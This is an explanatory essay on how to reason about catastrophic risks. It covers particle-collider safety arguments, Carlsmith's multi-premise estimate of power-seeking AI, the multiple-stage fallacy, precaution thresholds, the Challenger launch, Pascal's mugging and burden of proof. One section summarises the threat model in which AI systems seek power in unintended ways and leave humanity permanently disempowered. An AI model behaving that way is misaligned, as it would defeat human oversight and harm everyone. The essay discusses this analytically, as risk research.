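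| A neutral black hole would take longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to do serious damage | The extra dimensions affect gravity at distances beyond about 20 nanometres |
| Fast-growing black holes would already have destroyed dense stars called white dwarfs | The calculations of how white dwarfs trap and feed black holes are wrong |

For the last two steps, Giddings and Mangano assumed black holes would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star. Even so, any black hole able to destroy the Earth before the Sun dies would have destroyed white dwarfs much faster. Astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old, so such black holes should not exist.

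Several independent arguments are much more reliable than one. If three arguments each have a 1% chance of a serious flaw, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a million. But if a single mistake could ruin all three, and the chance of that mistake is 1 in 1,000, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 1,000.

The arguments about black holes are not fully independent, but one connection between them strengthens the case that the collider is safe. Black holes are thought to decay and to lose their charge through similar quantum processes. If physicists are wrong about the decay, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too. Black holes would then be stable but charged, and the cosmic-ray argument would apply to them. A black hole would be dangerous only if it lost its charge but did not decay, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent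 theory in which that happens.

The arguments were more independent of each other than the people making them were. Mangano was an author of both papers, the review by Ellis and colleagues relied on his work with Giddings for its analysis of black holes, and four of the review's five authors worked at CERN. The two papers are therefore not independent checks on each other, although this doesn't make them wrong.

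### Was the safety case good enough?

Ord and colleagues praised the safety report for using several arguments, but concluded that it should not be the final word. They noted that destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the world's population at the time. If society were willing to accept an average of 1,000 deaths from running the collider, the risk of destruction would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the argument were only 1 in 10,000, the risk of destruction given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

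One influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) put the chance of a strangelet disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was about 0.3%, far greater than the estimated risk. Five years after RHIC started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was not enough to show that such collisions are safe, because nobody would be alive to notice if they weren't. They corrected for this and estimated a risk below one in a trillion per year.

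Ord and his co-authors call this a demonstrated flaw. But if Thomas is right that survival is ordinary evidence of low risk, there was no such bias to correct. The episode is still a good reason for caution, because experts had approved an argument that depended on a disputed assumption they hadn't examined.

The 0.15% threshold is less persuasive. Someone can meet it easily if they think, even before anyone produces a safety argument, that a new physics experiment has only a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth. The formula can't settle which prior to choose. Ord and his colleagues were right to ask for an explicit estimate, but their figures don't show that running the collider was unreasonable.

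They also suggested ways to make such arguments more reliable. If a theory predicts small disasters as well as large ones, researchers can check how often the small ones happen. Other teams can repeat the calculations or try to reach the same result from different theories. To reduce unconscious bias, one group can try to assess the risk objectively while a second plays devil's advocate by arguing that the experiment is dangerous. The two groups then repeatedly criticise each other's work and update their estimates.

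The LHC has been producing high-energy collisions since 2010 without destroying the Earth. This rules out an immediate disaster but is weaker evidence against a slow one. In one scenario that Giddings and Mangano considered, a trapped black hole could take tens of thousands of years to grow. The main evidence against such black holes still comes from old stars.

Physicists also have to repeat the analysis for more powerful machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, did this for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. They used an improved method to calculate how many black holes the Earth would capture, and considered new ways black holes could form in space. They ruled out stable black holes with an electric charge.

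### Would this forbid dropping a pencil?

Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. If even a tiny chance of a flaw in a safety argument is cause for concern, it may seem that people should never do anything.

Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. The two risks cancel out, and people can decide for ordinary reasons. The collider is different because physicists had identified specific ways that running it might be dangerous, but no comparable dangers from leaving it off.

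This answer works for pencils, but an inventive person can always describe how a particular action might end the world. The description matters only if it gives us reason to think disaster is more likely when someone acts than when they don't. Black holes and strangelets came from theories that physicists had developed for other reasons, whereas a story invented to make pencils seem dangerous would have no such support. Cases in between will be harder, especially when inaction is also dangerous. For example, research on a virus could start a pandemic or help prevent one, so a flaw in the safety argument could hide a risk from doing the research or from not doing it.

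Another objection is that the formula also applies to the paper that proposed it, and Ord and his co-authors accept this. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. In their example, a reader should then give 90% weight to the report's figure of one in a billion and 10% to the method's figure of one in a million. The result is about one in 10 million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

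### Arguments that predict doom

The same formula lowers very high estimates. Suppose an author argues that a new technology is 99% likely to end civilisation. A listener can't find a mistake, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the argument is sound. If it isn't, she would put the risk at 2%. Her estimate should be:

(0.99 × 0.5) + (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.505

She should therefore put the chance of catastrophe at about 50%. If she gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, her estimate falls to about 12%. That is far below 99%, but it is six times the 2% she would have given without the argument, so an argument she doubts can still change her estimate a great deal.

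Anyone who is almost certain of doom also has to be almost certain of the argument for it. Suppose the risk of doom is 2% if the argument fails. A person can then be 99.99% sure of doom only if the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is about 1 in 10,000 or less. Few forecasts about politics or new technology deserve that much trust. A believer might answer that disaster would be likely even if this argument failed, because there are several others. That is a good answer if the arguments are independent, just as several safety arguments are better than one.

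### Six steps to catastrophe, ten steps to AGI

An argument with many steps can go wrong in more places, so some authors give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities together. Two well-known examples concern AI, and both are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

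| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than 1 trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
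| This leaves nearly all of humanity permanently without power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. He said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that low and high guesses for each premise gave results from 1% to 40%. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He also warned that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

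The choice of steps is partly a matter of judgement. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a similar list, but separates two claims that Carlsmith's third premise combines: that AI systems will have the wrong goals, and that they will seek power to achieve them.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the same method to argue that powerful AI would not arrive soon. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

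| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running them costs less than 25 dollars an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
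| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. This doesn't directly contradict Carlsmith's 65% for his first premise, because he allowed 27 more years and didn't require AI to be cheap or to control robots. But even allowing for different definitions, a chance below 1% by 2043 is hard to reconcile with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, in which the median superforecaster expected AGI by 2047, assuming that it arrives this century.

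### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves wrote that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, made the same complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that people like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%. The product of n steps then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three steps, about 1.6% for six and 0.1% for ten. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

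The two AI estimates partly fit this pattern. Carlsmith's probabilities are equivalent to about 61% at every step, and those of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders to about 58%. If Carlsmith had used ten steps at his average, he would have reached about 0.7% instead of 5%, so much of the difference between the two results comes from the number of steps. This doesn't prove that either is wrong, because some events do need ten things to happen.

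The most important mistake is to treat related steps as independent. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile or robust. In a fragile world, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and in a robust world each has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world she lives in should give each step, considered alone, a 50% chance. Multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%. But the true chance of all six steps happening is half of 0.9⁶ plus half of 0.1⁶, or about 27%. Once the first step happens, the world is probably fragile, so the chance of the second rises to 82%. If the second happens too, the chance of the third rises to 89%.

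Carlsmith tried to avoid this mistake by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did the same. They thought, for example, that a world close to building transformative AI would produce chips much faster than today's world does, but would also face a higher risk of war. These adjustments are hard because a person has to imagine being surprised several times and work out what else she would then believe.

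The product can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to the same result. For example, someone might release a dangerous AI system by accident, even if it didn't seem attractive to use. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound for this reason and suggested adding a percentage point or two. He doubted that the missing routes made up more than half of the total risk.

He also tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This only weakly supports the original figure, because he had deliberately made the two versions consistent. Soares used his own numbers for both versions and got 77% with three premises but 69% with six, even though he was trying to avoid the fallacy.

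Soares also pointed out that someone can divide survival into steps. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take safety seriously. If the probabilities of these steps are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. The method can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which one the author divides up.

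Carlsmith replied that the two cases are not equivalent. Humanity might survive even if not all three of those conditions held, for instance if the technical problem were so easy that even careless researchers could solve it, but the catastrophe he described seems to require most of his premises. Some claims do combine several unlikely events, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. Stating such a claim as a single premise would hide how improbable it is.

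Carlsmith's reply is a good defence of multiplication, but not of any particular set of numbers. People who don't multiply can make the opposite mistake. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes a 1974 passage in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. They start from the probability of a single step and don't lower it enough. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all happening. A forecaster can guard against both errors by estimating the whole event directly, multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and looking for the reason if the two answers differ widely.

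The flawed-argument formula applies to these products as well. Suppose a reader accepts every number that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give, but thinks there is a 10% chance that they have missed a route or misjudged how the steps are related. If they have made such a mistake, she would put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 20%. Her overall estimate is then about 2.4%, six times theirs. Suppose she also sees a 10% chance that Carlsmith's argument is flawed in the same way, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it were. Her estimate is then about 6.6%, only slightly above his 5%.

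## Do higher stakes lower the standard of proof?

Someone who has allowed for mistakes in an argument that a catastrophe is coming may be left with a credence of 1%, or 0.1%, which is far too low for her to believe the claim. She may still have good reason to investigate it, or to pay for some protection, because believing, investigating and acting have different thresholds. People insure their houses against fire without believing that there will be one. Higher stakes clearly lower the thresholds for investigating and acting, but philosophers dispute whether they affect the threshold for believing.

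### When a precaution is worth its cost

Suppose a catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk. The expected loss is pL without the precaution and (1 − r)pL with it, so the precaution saves prL on average. It is worth its cost when prL is greater than C, which means:

p > C/(rL)

If the precaution costs 1 billion dollars and removes a tenth of the risk of a 10,000 billion dollar loss, the threshold is 1/(0.1 × 10,000), or 0.1%. Someone who is 99.8% sure that the claim is false should still pay for the precaution, because at a 0.2% chance that the claim is true, it saves 2 billion dollars on average. The threshold depends heavily on the precaution's cost and effectiveness, as the table shows for a fixed loss of 10,000 billion dollars.

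| Cost (billion dollars) | Fraction of the risk removed | Probability above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.001 | Never |

Someone with a credence of 1% should take the first two precautions and refuse the rest. High stakes therefore don't justify every precaution. People who argue that a danger is real also have to show their remedy would reduce it.

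Any harm a precaution does counts against it. Suppose a one-year pause in some field of biology would remove a tenth of the risk of an outbreak that kills all 8 billion people, but would delay by a year a treatment that saves a million lives a year. Counting only lives, the pause is worth it if the risk of the outbreak is above 1 million/(0.1 × 8 billion), or about 0.13%.

A precaution can also cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. If the probability of this is q, the threshold rises by about q/r. In the second row of the table, a q of 1 in 1,000 would raise the threshold from 0.1% to 1.1%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction, restrictions can't be justified as protection against extinction, however likely extinction is.

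Investigating a danger usually requires a lower credence than acting on it. Suppose a woman's credence that a danger is real is 0.05%, half of what she would need to pay for the precaution in the second row. A study would detect the danger 90% of the time if it is real and give a false alarm 1% of the time if it is not. If the study raises an alarm, her credence rises to about 4%, so she should pay for the precaution even though the danger is probably not real. Across all possible results, the study is worth up to about 440 million dollars to her. If it costs 10 million, it is worth doing at any credence above about 1 in 45,000. A study is worth nothing for this purpose if no result would change what anyone does.

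### Price's "Big bang, low bar"

Price (2024) proposes the slogan, in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar should be for taking a risk seriously. He hopes it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that people can hold prominent commentators to it.

Price mainly criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The editorial called warnings of extinction fearmongering, and suggested that they help technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price replies that some of the field's leading scientists had given these warnings, and that *Nature* had no comparable expertise on the other side. Without claiming that the warnings are correct, he argues that anyone who dismisses them should first estimate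 the chance of being wrong, and ask whether it is low enough given how large the possible loss is.

Price is right if taking a risk seriously means investigating it, but his principle does not settle how much to spend on the risk or whether other problems should come first. *Nature* was partly concerned with priorities, as was *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a response to that year's statement on extinction from AI. It argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and raises the question of whether extinction from AI is as pressing as a pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change. It also says that if the signatories believe current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once.

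That conclusion doesn't follow, because a shutdown means giving up far more than most other precautions do. A person can consistently think the risk is high enough to justify research but too low to justify a shutdown. The point about urgency is better. If work on a danger would be just as useful in ten years, it makes sense to help people who are ill now first. Price answers that responsible regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk, and that decisions made now may limit what people can do later. Whether waiting would make a precaution less effective depends on the case.

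Price also suggests a numerical threshold, based on air travel. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and have perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But AI has no equivalent of a flight, so it is unclear whether the limit applies to each new system, each year or the whole technology. The comparison also ignores what would have to be given up to reduce the risk further, which affects how much risk is acceptable.

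### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Cold weather had affected the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the contractor Thiokol, had warned his managers that people could die if the seals failed. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after one NASA official said he was "appalled" and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

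NASA's managers and engineers also disagreed widely about how dangerous the shuttle was in general. The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Past experience favoured the engineers, since 121 of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed. Feynman thought special care might reduce the failure rate to below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

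The managers relied on the success of earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded some O-rings, but only to a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the damage varied, so it could be three times worse on the next flight. The 24 safe flights before the accident were also weak evidence. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79% chance of completing them all, so the safe flights favoured the managers' figure over 1 in 100 by a likelihood ratio of less than 1.3. NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights.

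Suppose that losing the shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as a delay, and that waiting for warmer weather would have halved the risk. Delaying was then justified if the risk of launching was above 1/(0.5 × 1,000), or 0.2%. The engineers' usual figure of 1% was five times this threshold, even without allowing for the cold, while the managers' figure of 0.001% was 1/200 of it. Both groups could therefore have accepted Price's principle and still disagreed about launching.

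The managers' mistake was being too sure of their own estimate. If they had given the engineers' figure a 1 in 5 chance of being right, they would have put the overall risk at just over 0.2%, which was high enough to justify waiting.

### Do the stakes affect what one should believe?

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this risk forces scientists to make value judgements. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug contains no lethal ingredient needs to be surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

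Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, has defended this argument more recently. Emergency departments accept a very high rate of false alarms because missing a heart attack could be fatal, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Douglas argues that scientists should have to consider the consequences of their mistakes, since society holds everyone else responsible for doing so.

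The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. For example, a virologist could say that a virus has a 1% chance of causing a pandemic, and a government and a tourist could each weigh that figure against their own stakes. Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that the virologist must accept the hypothesis that 1% is the right figure before she reports it, so she still has to decide when her evidence is good enough. She can reduce the problem by giving a range and explaining her choices, but she can't remove it.

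Some philosophers go further and argue that stakes affect what a person knows or may reasonably believe. Suppose a man is 95% sure that a cake contains no nuts. He would eat it himself without checking, but he would read the label before giving it to a child with a severe allergy. These philosophers say he may know that the cake contains no nuts in the first case but not in the second. Their opponents say that his evidence and confidence are the same in both cases, and that the stakes change only what he should do.

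Both sides can agree that he should read the label. For claims of catastrophe, though, the stakes should not affect the credence, because they would then count twice. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.08% in a claim that extinction is coming, and would need 0.1% to justify a precaution. That threshold is already low because extinction would be so terrible. If she raises her credence to 0.1% for the same reason, she will take the precaution without any new evidence.

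Stakes matter more for flat statements such as "there is no danger", which encourage other people to stop looking for danger. When a mistake could kill billions, it is reasonable to want stronger evidence for such a statement, but the stakes don't justify announcing on weak evidence that disaster is coming.

### Pascal's mugging

As the loss L grows, the threshold C/(rL) falls towards zero. A person could therefore justify any precaution, even with an absurd claim, as long as the claimed loss was large enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God, but Yudkowsky's problem arises even when all the numbers are finite.

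*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the problem into a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him, and promises to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks the chance of this is only 1 in 10 quadrillion. But multiplying the two numbers gives an expected gain of 100 happy days, far more than the one he would lose, so he hands over the wallet.

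In arguments about catastrophe, the huge number is usually the number of people who could live in the future. For example, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, which gives an expected 10⁴⁸. Reducing the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would then save 10²⁸ lives on average, far more than any other charity could. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub uses this kind of reasoning to ask for a pint, relying on plausible claims about the long-term future instead of magic.

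Some philosophers accept that tiny chances of enormous outcomes should decide what we do. Russell (2021) examines two arguments for this view in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Most people would refuse to hand a stranger their wallet over a tiny chance of an enormous outcome, but every way of justifying that refusal has drawbacks.

**Lower priors for larger claims.** Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies to Bostrom that Pascal's credence should fall as the promised sum rises. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way about money, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying 100 livres but a much lower chance of repaying 20,000. To stop the mugger completely, the credence has to fall at least as fast as the promise grows. Yudkowsky pointed out that priors based on the length of a hypothesis's shortest description, a common method, do not fall this fast, because a mugger needs only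 a few symbols to name a number far larger than the number of atoms in the known universe.

Robin Hanson suggested a reason for the probability to fall much more steeply. If one person can decide the fate of N others, few people can be in that position, so the prior chance of being in it should be about 1 in N. The expected value of the mugger's offer is then the same however many lives he mentions.

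Penalising large claims can make a prior too low for any evidence to overcome. *Pascal's Muggle* describes a stranger who offers to save an unimaginable number of lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers and makes a giant silhouette appear. A listener whose prior was low enough would still have to believe that the offer was bogus. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends extreme confidence that such a stranger is lying or mistaken, but concedes that penalising large claims will not prevent every reckless gamble.

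Hanson's penalty is also less relevant to warnings of catastrophe than it may seem, because it applies to the claim that one person has extraordinary influence, not to the claim that billions of people are in danger. An asteroid could threaten everyone on Earth without giving anyone extraordinary influence.

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator, proposed discounting poorly supported estimates. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are too few to trust. One beer-rating site deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews, each giving an average rating, to every beer's real ones.

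Karnofsky applied the same idea to the value of actions. Suppose experience suggests that this value follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone then claims that a particular action is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. Bayes' rule gives an average of 0 and X, weighted by the inverse squares of the two standard deviations:

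(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

A claimed value of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claimed value of 10 to about 0.1, and a claimed value of 1,000 to about 0.001, so a larger claim ends up being worth less. Better evidence reverses this. If research reduced the error on the second estimate from 10 to 1, the action's value would rise from about 0.1 to 5.

The result depends heavily on the bell curve, which gives an action worth 10 a prior probability of about 1 in 10²³. Some actions, such as eradicating smallpox, have done vastly more good than most, so the real spread may be much wider. GiveWell admits that the prior is hard to justify, since it is unclear whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, health charities or all charities. The method also discounts new hazards, because the first estimates of them are nearly always rough. That is a reason to fund research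 before expensive precautions.

GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that adjusting the probability isn't enough, and that people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. This caution protects them from clever arguments, but it favours doing nothing even when that is dangerous.

**Ignoring tiny probabilities.** The Marquis de Condorcet suggested ignoring probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel chose 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton chose 1 in 2 quadrillion. But people can divide a large risk into small ones that each fall below the cut-off. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road without looking both ways carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. With Condorcet's cut-off, a person could ignore that risk every time. If she crossed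 one road a day without looking for 70 years, she would have about an 18% chance of serious injury.

A cut-off also makes a tiny difference in probability matter too much. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers a hundred years with 99.9% of the previous ticket's chance, and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working. With Borel's cut-off, the person would accept 13,808 exchanges and refuse the next, even though it has the same terms as the others.

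Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain outcomes has one of three unattractive implications. It can recommend giving up something certain and good for a tiny chance of something vast. It can allow people to refuse any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

**Limiting how much outcomes can matter.** If there is an upper limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, the mugger eventually can't promise anything better. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has such a limit, because another year of suffering seems just as bad however many came before it. The limit also has to be high enough to distinguish ordinary disasters from extinction, and there is no agreed way to set it.

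### At what probabilities does the problem begin?

There is no agreed boundary, but *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives a useful one. It argues that risks of at least 1 in a million raise no special problem, because people routinely guard against them. For example, nobody thinks pilots are foolish to practise for engine failures, though jet engines fail only about once in 400,000 flight hours and these failures cause a fatal crash in fewer than 1 in a million flights. A probability of 1 in 10 billion seems more like the one in Pascal's mugging.

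A commenter on the post adds that even smaller probabilities can justify action if they come from good evidence. Astronomers might use long records of observations to calculate that a new telescope has a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. The mugger's figure, by contrast, is a guess that could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

Pascal's mugging depends on the probability that paying will make a difference, which is the probability of the danger (p) multiplied by the fraction of that risk that paying would remove (r). Price says the mugging is irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people give for disaster are far from tiny. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is thousands of times higher than 1 in a million. But these are estimates of p alone. If p is 50% and a project removes a trillionth of the risk, its chance of preventing extinction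 is 1 in 2 trillion.

Greaves and MacAskill think it plausible that a 1 billion dollar programme of carefully targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the programme would save 80,000 lives on average, at 12,500 dollars each. One person's donation of 1,000 dollars would have only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of making the difference, but a million such donations would pay for the programme, so it makes more sense to judge the programme as a whole. Critics can still reject the 1 in 100,000 estimate, but they would then be disputing the evidence for an ordinary probability.

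The same problem arises when the case depends on a vast future. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad criticises the argument that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough. The largest estimates of the value of preventing extinction depend on two claims he calls extraordinary, that the risk is very high now and that it will soon fall steeply and stay low. He sees no reason to give a 1% chance to both being true without substantial evidence. Anyone can invent equally grand claims, such as a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols forever, and most of them deserve a tiny probability.

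Richard Yetter Chappell, who made this argument, replied that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't simply assume his own priors are correct. That is fair, but it doesn't support 1% either. The choice of probability matters more each time someone applies the argument to another assumption. If an estimate depends on eight independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is below even Monton's cut-off.

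## Who should bear the burden of proof?

People can agree on how probable a danger must be before they act, and still never agree on whether it is that probable. The burden of proof determines what happens in the meantime, such as whether an experiment runs or a product goes on sale.

### Producing evidence and persuading

Lawyers distinguish the burden of production, a party's duty to offer enough evidence for a reasonable judge or jury to decide in its favour, from the burden of persuasion, the duty to convince them to whatever standard the law sets. Different sides can bear the two burdens. In an English criminal trial, a defendant who claims self-defence needs only some evidence that he was defending himself. The prosecution must then convince the jury beyond reasonable doubt that he was not.

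The standard of proof usually depends on which mistake would do more harm. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence, a standard between the civil and criminal ones, before committing someone to a psychiatric hospital against his will. Price applies the same reasoning to catastrophes and concludes that people who dismiss a risk need a much stronger case than people who raise it.

Philosophers of argument have looked for similar rules outside the courts. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who developed an influential theory of argumentation, held that anyone who advances a standpoint has to defend it if asked. Suppose one engineer claims that a new machine will destroy civilisation and another claims that it is safe. Both have something to prove, so requiring claimants to prove their claims doesn't settle who loses if neither can. A third engineer who doubts both claims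 has nothing to prove, but her doubts alone give her no reason to switch the machine on or to ban it.

In 1828 the theologian Richard Whately proposed a presumption in favour of existing institutions, so that whoever wants a change has to argue for it. With a new technology, both sides can claim this presumption. Developers are already free to build it, and their critics can point out that people have so far managed without it.

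### Three ways to assign the burden

| Who bears the burden | What they have to show | What happens if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever raises the alarm | The activity is dangerous | It goes ahead |
| Whoever creates the risk | The activity is safe enough | It stops |
| The critic first, then the developer | The critic shows a credible danger, and the developer then answers it | It goes ahead if the critic fails, and stops if the developer fails |

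The main argument for putting the burden of proof on those who raise the alarm is that anyone can describe a disaster, and nobody can prove that it will never happen. The main argument for putting it on those who create the risk is that they profit from the activity, know most about it and can test it, while other people share the danger without having chosen it. American law uses both rules. Since 1938 drug makers have had to show that a new medicine is safe before selling it, but most other goods can go on sale without anyone's approval.

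Suppose companies propose 100 new technologies, one of which would cause a catastrophe, though nobody can prove this in advance. Critics can describe a credible route to disaster for five of them, including the dangerous one. Developers can prove that 80 of the 99 harmless ones are safe, including three of the four that critics suspect. If critics have to prove danger, all 100 go ahead and the catastrophe happens. If developers have to prove safety, 80 go ahead, and society loses 19 harmless technologies to stop one dangerous one. If developers have to prove safety only when critics can describe a credible route to disaster, 98 go ahead, and society loses one harmless technology.

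The shifting burden does best in this example because the critics had noticed the dangerous technology. If they had overlooked the danger, as the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked the lithium-7 reactions, the technology would have gone ahead. A shifting burden therefore works only if someone looks for dangers beforehand.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to move the burden of proof away from people who raise alarms. Its weak form, as in the Rio Declaration of 1992, requires only that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage not postpone cost-effective measures merely because they lack full scientific certainty. The strong form appears in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, in which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners called for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment,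 even if nobody has fully established cause and effect. They wanted the activity's proponents to bear the burden of proof.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak form, but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form forbids every option. Banning nuclear power prevents reactor accidents, but it may lead people to burn more coal, which kills through air pollution and warms the climate. A rule against creating risks therefore forbids both building reactors and banning them. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, especially new and vivid ones. He does favour a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, if people also consider the downsides of the precautions.

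Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions should be proportional to the threat. He divides proportionality into two requirements. Consistency means that if a version of the principle recommends a precaution, it must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

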